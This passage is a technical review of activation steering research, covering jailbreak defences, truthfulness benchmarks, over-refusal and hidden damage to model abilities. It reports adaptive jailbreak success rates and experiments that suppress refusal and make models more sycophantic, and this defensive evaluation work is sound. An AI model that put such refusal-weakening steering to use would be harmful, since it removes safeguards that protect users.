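| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

Known jailbreaks almost stopped working, and MMLU scores barely changed. The adaptive attack, which the networks had never seen, was a harder test, and it still succeeded against Gemma about half the time. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points over five training runs, so Gemma's protection depended heavily on chance in training.

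Tran and colleagues say the method preserves performance on GSM8K, but Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy fell by almost half. It was just as low when they made the edit ten times weaker. Three quite different steering methods also reduced this model's accuracy to between 12% and 13%. The cause may therefore be something those tests shared, such as the software that applies the edits, rather than the safe region. The researchers don't explain the drop.

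Stronger settings were plainly costly. At α = 1, Qwen2-1.5B refused 77% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell to 37.8%.

A flat boundary produced most of the improvement, and a curved one added to it. In a separate test, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of prompts. The rate fell to 0.9% with 14 networks, each trained on one category of harm, and to 2.9% when simple linear classifiers replaced them. Using the learned boundary only to decide when to add or remove a fixed direction worked much less well than the full method, so the direction of the correction matters as well as its timing.

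The method has a mathematical guarantee that, under simplifying assumptions, edited states stay in the safe region or move toward it. The guarantee covers the score the networks compute, so if a harmful answer gets a positive score, the method leaves it unchanged.

### What each method needs

| Method | Examples behind the direction or region | Source of the threshold | Effect on ordinary tasks |
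|---|---|---|---|
| Target and mirror rules | 50 scenarios, each with an honest and a dishonest answer | Boundary between the two kinds of answer | Up to 16 MMLU points lost on Llama, under 1 on Qwen for honesty |
| Cap on the hacking direction | Labeled sentences from 24 coding runs | Range of values tried | No clear loss in 60 runs |
| Floor on coherent English | 168 pairs of answers that describe or act out a trait | Midpoint between describing and acting out | Not tested, since the adapter is for audits |
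| BarrierSteer | About 2.75 million labeled hidden states per model | Learned with the region | MMLU nearly unchanged, GSM8K halved on one of four models |

The three flat clamps need few examples because they rely on the assumption that one known direction captures the problem. BarrierSteer doesn't rely on that assumption but needs far more data, which automatic labeling makes easy to produce. Each answer's label applies to every token in it, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful answer are labeled unsafe.

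A threshold chosen to separate good examples from bad ones isn't calibrated for text that is neither. The honesty classifier has this problem, and so do BarrierSteer's networks, which were trained on answers to harmful prompts, not on math problems. Lu and colleagues avoided part of this problem with the Assistant Axis by setting their floor from a large collection of the model's own answers, including ordinary ones.

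Moving the threshold can't always fix the problem. Suppose honest answers have projections around 5, dishonest answers around −1, and ordinary text, such as exam questions, around 1. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 would spare most ordinary text and still catch most dishonest answers. But if ordinary text also had projections around −1, any threshold that caught the dishonest answers would catch ordinary text too, and only a different direction or a curved boundary could separate them. Herbster and colleagues don't report how much neutral text overlaps with dishonest answers on Llama, so we can't tell whether a lower threshold would be enough.

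## Do these edits change factual accuracy or refusal?

Steering toward truthfulness can change a model's factual answers, but a higher truthfulness score doesn't always mean fewer false statements. The model may only rank a list of answers differently or decline to answer more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, two norm-preserving methods raised a truthfulness score by more than 20 points but cut accuracy on math problems from 49% to about 1%. There is less evidence on refusal, because experiments with a fixed norm or a clamp have mostly tested edits meant to strengthen refusal, not whether other edits change it by accident.

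### Being right, being honest and declining to answer

One question in TruthfulQA asks where on Earth the sun literally never shines. The right answer is nowhere. If a model answers "Antarctica" because it learned that from its training text, the answer is wrong but not dishonest. The same answer is dishonest if the model would normally say "nowhere" but is following a system prompt to mislead the user. "I have no comment" is neither wrong nor dishonest. Refusing a harmful request is a separate behavior, since the model may be able to answer correctly.

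Accuracy, honesty and refusal need separate tests. MMLU and GSM8K measure whether a model's answers are correct. MASK measures whether a model contradicts what it believes, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reported large gains on it. A refusal test needs both harmful and harmless requests. TruthfulQA scores mix correctness with declining to answer, and the benchmark doesn't establish what the model believes, so a better score is weak evidence that a model lies less.

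### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Many of the questions invite a common misconception. It has multiple-choice and free-text versions.

In the multiple-choice form, the experimenter computes the log-probability that the model assigns to each reference answer, rather than asking it to pick a letter. The main score, MC1, is the share of questions on which the best true answer has a higher log-probability than every false one. MC2 is the share of the reference answers' total probability that goes to true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that have a higher log-probability than every false one. Suppose two true answers have log-probabilities of −20 and −23, and a false one has −21. The model passes MC1 and scores 74% on MC2 and 50% on MC3.

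A log-probability of −20 is a probability of about 2 in a billion, so the test compares sentences that the model would almost never write word for word. Its answers in free generation could be entirely different. The test also gives the model no way to decline to answer.

An edit could also raise the score by changing the style of the answers. Most of the true answers to the question about the sun deny its premise, so an edit that made denials more likely could raise the score without making the model more accurate about geography. Several of the steered model's sample answers in the paper by You and colleagues begin with "There is no" or "There are no". One is that there is no credible evidence that Neil Armstrong is still alive, followed by the date of his death. Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from more frequent denials.

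In the free-text form, the model writes an answer, and two judge models assess whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, and the prompt used by You and colleagues instructs the model to give that answer unless it is completely certain. A model can therefore get a near-perfect truthfulness score by declining to answer almost every question.

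Researchers combine the two scores to prevent this, but not always in the same way. You et al. multiply the two rates. If 82.3% of answers are truthful and 58.6% are informative, the product is 48.2%, but the share of answers that are both could be anywhere from 40.9% to 58.6%. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili et al. count the answers that are both, which is more useful.

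### Spherical Steering and free-text answers

You et al. compared their rotation method on two chat models with five worked examples in the prompt and with three other edits. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds a direction at selected attention heads, contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one to the residual stream, and SADI-HEAD rescales the entries of selected heads' outputs. All scores are percentages.

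| Model and method | MC1 | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 34.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| Five examples | 38.3 | 89.2 | 43.7 | 38.9 |
| ITI | 37.7 | 89.7 | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| CAA | 36.0 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| SADI-HEAD | 38.5 | 80.3 | 63.7 | 51.2 |
| Spherical Steering | 50.0 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 35.9 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
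| Five examples | 43.3 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 76.9 |
| ITI | 40.2 | 99.6 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| CAA | 40.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| SADI-HEAD | 39.3 | 97.0 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| Spherical Steering | 48.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

On Llama, rotation raised MC1 by almost 16 points, but the share of false free-text answers barely changed, from 17.7% to 17.9%. The combined score rose because the model gave more informative answers. Answering more questions at about the same error rate is still an improvement, but it is a much smaller change in what the model says than the MC1 gain suggests.

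Spherical Steering's rotation did reduce the rate of false statements from Qwen, from 16.4% to 12.0%, while Qwen's answers stayed about as informative. ITI and CAA nearly eliminated Qwen's false statements but left almost a third of its answers uninformative. When asked for great investments with no risk, a model steered by addition replied "I have no comment." With rotation, it explained that every investment carries some risk. Qwen's combined score with five examples in its prompt was within a point of its score with rotation, so rotation clearly beat ordinary prompting only in the multiple-choice form of the test.

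Rotating at more layers widened the gap between the two forms. In another experiment on the Llama chat model, rotating at three layers instead of one raised MC1 only from 45.4% to 47.1%, while the share of informative answers rose from 62.9% to 92.7%. The share of truthful answers fell slightly, from 82.9% to 80.3%.

A sweep of steering strengths on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no chat training, shows how far a multiple-choice score can mislead:

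| Strength | MC1 | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

MC1 is highest at full strength, where nearly nine in ten answers are uninformative, so tuning the method on MC1 alone would select the setting at which the model is least useful.

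You et al. also fitted separate directions for five other multiple-choice tests. Rotation beat the best competing method by 11 points on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, it scored 62.1%, compared with 60.7% for SADI-HEAD. These results are consistent with steering mostly changing how a model ranks plausible answers and adding little knowledge.

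### The optimal-bridge method

COBRAS, the method of Dalili and colleagues, treats hidden states from true and false answers as two clouds of points on a sphere and looks for the most natural way to move one cloud onto the other (a Schrödinger bridge). The solution sets how strongly each example attracts or repels a given hidden state, so the direction of the edit varies from state to state.

The method was fitted on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other half, using the base versions of four models. The table gives the share of free-text answers that were both truthful and informative. ODESteer also adapts its direction to each hidden state, but it moves the state by addition and doesn't preserve its norm.

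| Model | Unsteered | CAA | ODESteer | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 37.9% | 32.1% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 60.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 67.7% | 69.2% | 61.4% | 69.7% |

COBRAS has the highest average on every model, but its lead over the next-best method is clear only on Llama. It beat ODESteer by 1.2 points on Mistral and 0.5 on Qwen, and Linear-AcT by 0.3 on Falcon. These margins are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

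False statements became rarer. Dalili and colleagues scored each answer for both truthfulness and informativeness. In Mistral, truthful answers rose from 41.7% to 85.2%. Answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 29.5 points, and the other 14 points, about a third of the gain, came from truthful answers that told the user little. With Spherical Steering on Llama, such answers made up about half of the gain. On Qwen, Spherical Steering raised truthfulness by 4.6 points but lowered the combined score.

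Some steered answers also contained new errors. When asked where the sun never shines, the unsteered Mistral answered the South Pole. Its answer with COBRAS was that the sun shines everywhere, which is acceptable, but it also included the false claim that the sun always shines on the entire surface of the Earth.

### Does the fixed norm explain the gain?

Neither paper isolates the effect of the norm, because the methods each one compares also differ in how far they rotate hidden states, which tokens or layers they edit, and, in some cases, which directions they use.

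Both papers tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but rotation's advantage over addition differs greatly between them. You et al. found that rotation (Spherical Steering) raised the combined score from 36.2% to 54.0%, while addition (CAA) raised it only to 39.0%. Dalili et al. found that the same methods raised it from 43.0% to 63.5% and 61.0%, respectively. Rotation's gain is similar in both papers, but its lead over addition is 15 points in the first and 2.5 in the second. The most likely reason is that Dalili et al. ran addition at a better setting, although the papers also calculate the combined score differently. On three of the four models Dalili et al. compared, addition did slightly better than Spherical Steering.

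You and colleagues compared ungated rotation with CAA at equal loss of effective rank. At a loss of about 50, rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher on the multiple-choice form, and it improved free-text answers where CAA left them about the same or made them worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm either, because the two edits can still turn hidden states by different angles.

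Dalili and colleagues come closest with a version of COBRAS that uses straight-line geometry instead of the sphere. The combined score on Llama fell from 63.6% to 61.5%, and math accuracy fell from 49.5% to 15.1%. But the change also affected the gate that decides how strongly to steer each prompt. The new gate let through far more steering on math problems, which is enough to explain the loss in math accuracy, so that loss isn't strong evidence for staying on the sphere.

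Aparin and Gaintseva made the cleaner comparison by rotating hidden states to the same angle with different norms. They found that the norm affects the stability and downstream effects of steering, but keeping it fixed did not improve task scores at high steering strength. They scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice, so their result does not show whether the norm affects how often a model makes false statements or declines to answer when it writes its own responses.

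### More truthful and less accurate

Steering toward truthfulness can make a model worse at getting facts right. Dalili and colleagues fitted COBRAS on TruthfulQA and then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, by checking whether the model gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. As they relaxed the gate on Llama, its TruthfulQA score rose from 62.1% to 66.3%, but its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.9% to 60.3%, compared with 67.1% without steering. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell by about two points for Mistral and didn't fall for Qwen.

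Math suffered much more. The table shows four methods on Llama-3.1-8B, all fitted on TruthfulQA, first without a gate and then with one.

| Method | Truthful and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| CAA | 61.0% → 58.6% | 15.8% → 48.9% | 59.8% → 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% → 58.2% | 20.4% → 49.5% | 60.4% → 61.6% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% → 61.7% | 1.0% → 47.3% | 45.5% → 61.6% |
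| COBRAS | 68.1% → 63.6% | 1.3% → 47.7% | 48.5% → 61.6% |

The two methods that keep the norm lowered accuracy the most. They also steered truthfulness a little harder, so this doesn't prove that keeping the norm is harmful. The accuracy figures count refusals as wrong answers. Since these edits make the model more reluctant to commit to an answer on TruthfulQA, some of the lost math points could be problems it declined to solve.

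The gate in the table weakens the edit when the prompt's hidden state lies far from the false examples used to fit the method. It restored all four methods but lowered truthfulness by 2 to 5 points. The gate is also sensitive to its cutoff. In a separate sweep with COBRAS on Llama, raising the cutoff from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the distances between examples cut math accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%.

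Prompt format may explain part of the success. The math and MMLU prompts contained worked examples in their own formats, while the search queries used the same instruction as TruthfulQA. COBRAS's own gate kept 7% of the steering on math problems, almost none on MMLU and 50% on the search queries. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the gate responds to format as well as subject. A math problem phrased like a TruthfulQA question might therefore receive much more than 7% of the steering.

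COBRAS also tapers the edit for tokens that already lean toward the truthful direction. Removing the taper cut Llama's informative answers from 88.2% to 52.1%. Part of that drop came from stronger steering, but even with the average step reduced to match the tapered version, only 74.1% of answers were informative. Editing tokens less when they already lean truthful seems to help Llama, but Qwen did best with no taper.

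### SteeringSafety

The studies above fit one direction and check a few other abilities. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered five behaviors and measured the effect on 18 datasets, which they group into nine perspectives.

| Perspective | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining clearly harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Rejecting toxic statements about groups of people |
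| Implicit bias | Avoiding stereotypes in multiple-choice questions |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Staying faithful to a passage in the prompt |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Answering factual questions correctly without a passage |
| Social behaviors | Avoiding flattery, brand favoritism, claims to human traits and attempts to prolong a chat |
| Reasoning | Science and other questions, from simple to expert level, and long documents |
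| Epistemic integrity | Rejecting misconceptions and not altering a user's opinion when rewording it |
| Normative judgment | Everyday moral choices and political statements |

Extrinsic hallucination is close to factual error, and its test uses Wikipedia-based questions that the model has to answer from memory. Intrinsic hallucination means contradicting the text in front of the model, whether or not that text is true. It has three tests. In the first, the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model has to answer from the passage. If the passage says the moon is made of marshmallows, "marshmallows" is the right answer. In the second, the passage contradicts itself, and the model has to point this out. In the third, the passage lacks the answer, and the model has to decline. Steering that made a model stick to real-world facts could therefore raise one hallucination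 score and lower the other.

The main experiments used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The targets were less of each kind of hallucination, less of each kind of bias, and suppressed refusal, which the researchers included to measure how robust that safeguard is. They applied five methods:

| Method | Direction | Edit | Result for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference between means | Remove the projection | (0, 4) |
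| ACE | Difference between means | Set the projection to the contrasting examples' average, here 1 | (1, 4) |
| CAA | Difference between means on multiple-choice pairs | Add a vector | (6, 4) |
| PCA | Main direction of variation | Add a vector | (6, 4) |
| LAT | Main direction of variation among differences between pairs | Add vectors at several layers | (6, 4) after one layer |

All five methods change the norm as a by-product, and none restores it. DIM and ACE resemble a clamp because they fix the projection at one value, but they do this to every hidden state they edit, whereas activation capping moves a state only if it is past a threshold. The results are therefore not direct evidence about rotation or capping.

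Siu and colleagues summarize each run with two numbers. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, so raising a score from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. Entanglement is their measure of side effects:

entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the target. If two scores move by 10 points in opposite directions and two don't move, entanglement is 7.1 points. Improvements and losses count equally, so a high value means that the model changed a lot, but not necessarily for the worse.

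Reducing hallucination was hard. Extrinsic hallucination hardly responded in Gemma and Qwen, although CAA and PCA improved accuracy by roughly 50% over the baseline in Llama. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement for both kinds of hallucination together gives these ratios:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
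| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

A negative ratio means the edit made hallucination worse. Four of the five methods had negative ratios on Gemma, even though the researchers had chosen each method's layer and strength based on validation performance. PCA, the best method on Llama, was among the worst on Gemma.

Edits that worked often changed other behaviors too. Steering against intrinsic hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all the hallucination experiments, the political shifts ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right. Steering Llama against extrinsic hallucination also reduced intrinsic hallucination when done with PCA, but increased it when done with CAA. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Suppressing refusal made models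 more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. It also lowered moral judgment scores by up to 26% in some cases, but hardly affected them in Qwen. Social behaviors were the most fragile overall, with losses of up to 76%.

Reasoning scores barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%. The main scores here come from multiple-choice questions, and the model could write only 64 tokens. The collapse in math accuracy after truthfulness steering came from a different kind of test, GSM8K, which requires a worked solution in which one bad step can ruin the answer. In the Llama results above, CAA lowered accuracy by 2 points on MMLU and 33 on GSM8K. The researchers also discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without that filter, steering against hallucination became more effective, but side effects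 often more than doubled.

A third version steered only when the prompt's hidden state was similar enough to a reference direction. This usually had a similar effect on the target to unfiltered steering, with much smaller side effects. It failed for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the method steered when it shouldn't have.

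### Refusing too much and too little

An edit can damage refusal by making a model decline harmless requests or accept harmful ones. Pushing every hidden state toward refusal makes the model refuse everything, so Siu and colleagues left this edit out of their benchmark. Their refusal test contains only harmful requests, so it can't detect whether the other edits make a model refuse harmless ones.

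Selective edits meant to strengthen refusal can keep over-refusal low, as BarrierSteer did at its chosen settings. Lu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal under activation capping.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) steers models to resist several categories of harmful request, and its norm-preserving rotation defended better than a matched additive update. A plot showed that both edits left the hidden states of harmless prompts mostly unchanged, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how many harmless requests the models refused. The additive edit may also have turned the states less, and that could explain the difference instead of the norm. For example, a step as long as the arc of a 45-degree rotation would have turned them by only 38 degrees.

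Siu et al. found that steering for unrelated aims can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. None of the experiments described here shows that fixing the norm prevents this. You et al. and Dalili et al. ran no refusal tests. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't either, though their experimental design could have answered the question. Truthfulness steering could also cause over-refusal, since it makes models say "I have no comment" more often, but neither truthfulness paper includes tests on harmless requests for help.

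There is a geometric reason to doubt that keeping the norm fixed would help much. Suppose the first entry of (3, 4) represents truthfulness and the second represents refusal, and the truthfulness score is the first entry divided by the vector's length. Rotating the state to a score of 0.8 gives (4, 3). Adding a vector to reach the same score without changing the refusal entry gives (5.33, 4). RMSNorm turns both into (1.13, 0.85), so the next layer receives a refusal entry of 0.85 instead of the original 1.13. The norm can make a difference only later, when the model adds further updates to the running sum.

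A conditional clamp has a better chance of protecting refusal because it changes a state only when the projection crosses the threshold. Its effect therefore depends on how often harmful and harmless requests trigger it. Lu and colleagues don't report how often their clamp acts on everyday requests.

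## What tests would reveal hidden damage?

The tests most likely to reveal hidden damage compare the edited model with the original item by item, on text unrelated to the edit's purpose, and report the worst results as well as the average. They also need controls to rule out sampling noise and changes that any disturbance of the same size would cause. A few broad evaluations of steering have found side effects that a handful of benchmark averages would have missed. These evaluations mostly tested additive steering. Only one included a norm-preserving method, and none included activation capping.

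### Why a steady average can mislead

A real loss of 3 points in accuracy could easily go unnoticed on a 300-question test. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way.

Detecting a drop from 70% to 69% takes far more questions. If the edited and unedited models answer separate random samples, each needs

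n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.01² ≈ 33,000

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (its power). *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, does this calculation.

Testing the original and edited models on the same questions makes damage easier to detect, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its sample-size formula on such paired comparisons. If an edit changes 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 1 point, even though 11% of the answers changed. At that rate of change, a paired test needs about 8,600 questions to detect the 1-point drop and about 340 to detect a 5-point drop.

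*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in using standard calculators to estimate how many questions a paired comparison needs. The mistake is to apply the correction for pairing to the variance of one model's score instead of the variance of the difference between the two models' scores, which halves the estimate.

Averaging several answers per question also reduces noise when the model samples its answers at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons and averaging together let a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so the error bars have to treat each question as a unit.

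Even a perfect measurement of accuracy would miss the other 100 changes in the example, because they cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in models compressed by quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Accuracy on seven tests changed by 2% or less, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly balance because a model's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, so a small disturbance changes them more often. Quantizing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right by chance.

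Perplexity can hide changes because it averages over tokens. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each, its perplexity on them is 5. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, their product is the same, so the perplexity is still 5.

Dutta and colleagues also found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse in open conversation. They did not study steering, but after any edit, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones and leave accuracy unchanged. An edit meant to reduce dishonesty should not change answers to chemistry questions, so frequent flips on those questions are a warning even if accuracy stays the same.

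### SteerScope and the comparison with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far, using SteerScope to test 23 steering methods on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One of SteerScope's 15 metrics scores how clearly an answer expresses a target concept. Eleven measure side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, easy math, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three concern other languages and dependence on the training examples.

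The researchers divided each side effect by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results into a composite. A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of 10% of the range. They varied each method's strength where possible so they could compare side effects at different levels of success.

No method that edits hidden states both expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt and caused smaller side effects. A-PSR, a learned method that edits every layer and adjusts its strength to each token, expressed the concepts more clearly than the prompt but had a composite side effect of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one.

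The result depends little on weighting the side effects equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one, no method beat the prompt on both counts. When the weights favored only a few metrics, these shares fell to 88.6% and 92.1%.

Spherical Steering, the only norm-preserving method in the comparison, performed about as well as a random control, which was additive steering along the difference between two randomly chosen halves of the training examples. The table shows results for some of the methods on Gemma 2 2B. DiffMean is ordinary additive steering, and HyperSteer uses a second network to produce the steering vector. All scores run from 0 to 2, and losses are relative to the unsteered model in the same language. "Other" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

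| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
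| Random control | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

On the 2B model, Spherical Steering made the text less fluent without adding much of the concept. On the 9B model, it had little effect on fluency or on how much of the concept appeared. Its concept gain there was 0.031, compared with 0.034 for the random control.

This is a poor result for the method as configured, but it is weak evidence about preserving the norm. With SteerScope's settings, the method's gate opens only when the concept score is below about −0.005, so hidden states that are neutral or lean slightly toward the concept don't change. That rule makes sense for turning false answers into true ones, but here the task was to work a concept into an answer about something else. The gate may have stayed closed for most tokens, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often it opened, so this explanation is a guess.

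Tests in other languages revealed more damage than tests in English. On the 2B model, relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, and fluency fell more for 9. On the 9B model, the counts were 14 and 10 out of 15. The target concept usually came through about as strongly as in English, so a test that checked only whether steering still worked would have missed the extra damage.

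SteerScope could also miss damage, because the answers judged for relevance and fluency stop after 128 tokens and the math problems come from the easiest level of their benchmark. The task itself causes some loss of relevance, because the methods learned to mention the concept even where it doesn't fit. The researchers chose each method's strength for the language tests using the English evaluation prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make the English results look somewhat better than they should.

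### Losses that an average conceals

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's commercial tool Auto Steer at its default strength. The tool takes a request such as "be funny" and adjusts several learned features of the hidden state. The researchers used 14 such requests and 171 MMLU questions, and had the models reason in writing before answering. A judge model scored the requested behavior and the coherence of the answer on scales up to 5.

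| Model | Method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

The average loss is large, but some requests lowered accuracy far more than others. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when the tool made answers concise and 24.7% when it made them educational, about what guessing among four options would give. On the 70B model, making answers motivational cut accuracy to 36.3%.

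On the 70B model, the prompt may have preserved accuracy mostly because it changed the behavior so little, raising the behavior score by only 0.02 points. A fair comparison would need a prompt and an edit that change the behavior equally. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so part of the accuracy loss comes from answers in which the model made no recognizable choice. They tested the edit at only one strength, and a weaker setting might have done less damage.

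*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes each method's strength on separate data, then applies three pass-or-fail tests, called gates. The first requires a strong and stable effect on ordinary prompts. The second allows an average loss of at most 2 points on four ability benchmarks. The third requires the method to keep at least 80% of its effect under every kind of altered prompt. All four methods tested were additive.

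On refusal, none of the eight published combinations of model and method passed the first gate. On ability, the result can depend on the benchmark. Steering Llama 2 7B along the main direction of variation lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on reading comprehension and 14.4 on MMLU but raised it by 3.6 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, so testing only on GLUE would have missed the damage. Contrastive activation addition stayed within about a point of the unsteered model on all four benchmarks.

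The third gate rightly judges a method by its worst result. On Llama 2 13B, one method kept 97.6% of its effect on average but only 65.3% under the worst alteration, Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. But the score is flawed because it divides the probability of the desired answer under the altered prompt by its probability under the ordinary one. With two options, a model that can't read the altered prompt will give each about 50%, so the method will still score at least about 50%.

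Under Base64, the refusal probabilities were 46% to 51% for every model and method shown, so the models were probably guessing. Only one combination of model and method, on Gemma 7B, passed the gate, and it passed because its effect was weak to begin with. Its probability fell from 58% to 48%, a ratio of 0.83, while a combination that fell from 77% to 51% failed. Testing the unsteered model on the same encoded prompts would have shown whether the steering was fragile or the model couldn't read Base64.

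### Can side effects be predicted?

An experimenter can't test every behavior, so it would help to predict which ones will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers 67 behaviors, from asking clarifying questions to refusing harmful requests, in Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers steered each model toward one behavior at a time at five strengths. A judge model then scored every answer, about 128,000 per model, on all 67 behaviors.

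Steering one behavior changed another in 33% to 50% of behavior pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the largest was above 1 point. A shift between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation, so an edit that seems to affect many behaviors may be making answers longer and fuller, or shorter and plainer.

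A low cosine similarity between the steering direction and the refusal direction was no evidence that an edit was safe, although researchers often use it as a quick check. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which of two behaviors is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

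The forecasting method instead follows the edit through the next few layers:

predicted effect of i on j = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

Here vᵢ is the steering direction for behavior i, and rⱼ is the direction a linear probe uses to read behavior j a few layers later. The matrix W predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one. The researchers fitted both W and the probes to at most about 2,000 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. If vᵢ = (1, 0) and rⱼ = (0, 1), their cosine is 0, so the quick check predicts no effect. But if the intervening layers turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.4), the predicted effect is −0.4, and the edit should suppress behavior j.

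The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 68% to 78% of cases among the tenth of effects it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58% of cases. The method's ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.27 to 0.39. Because the measurements were noisy, a perfect method would have reached about 0.8 to 0.9.

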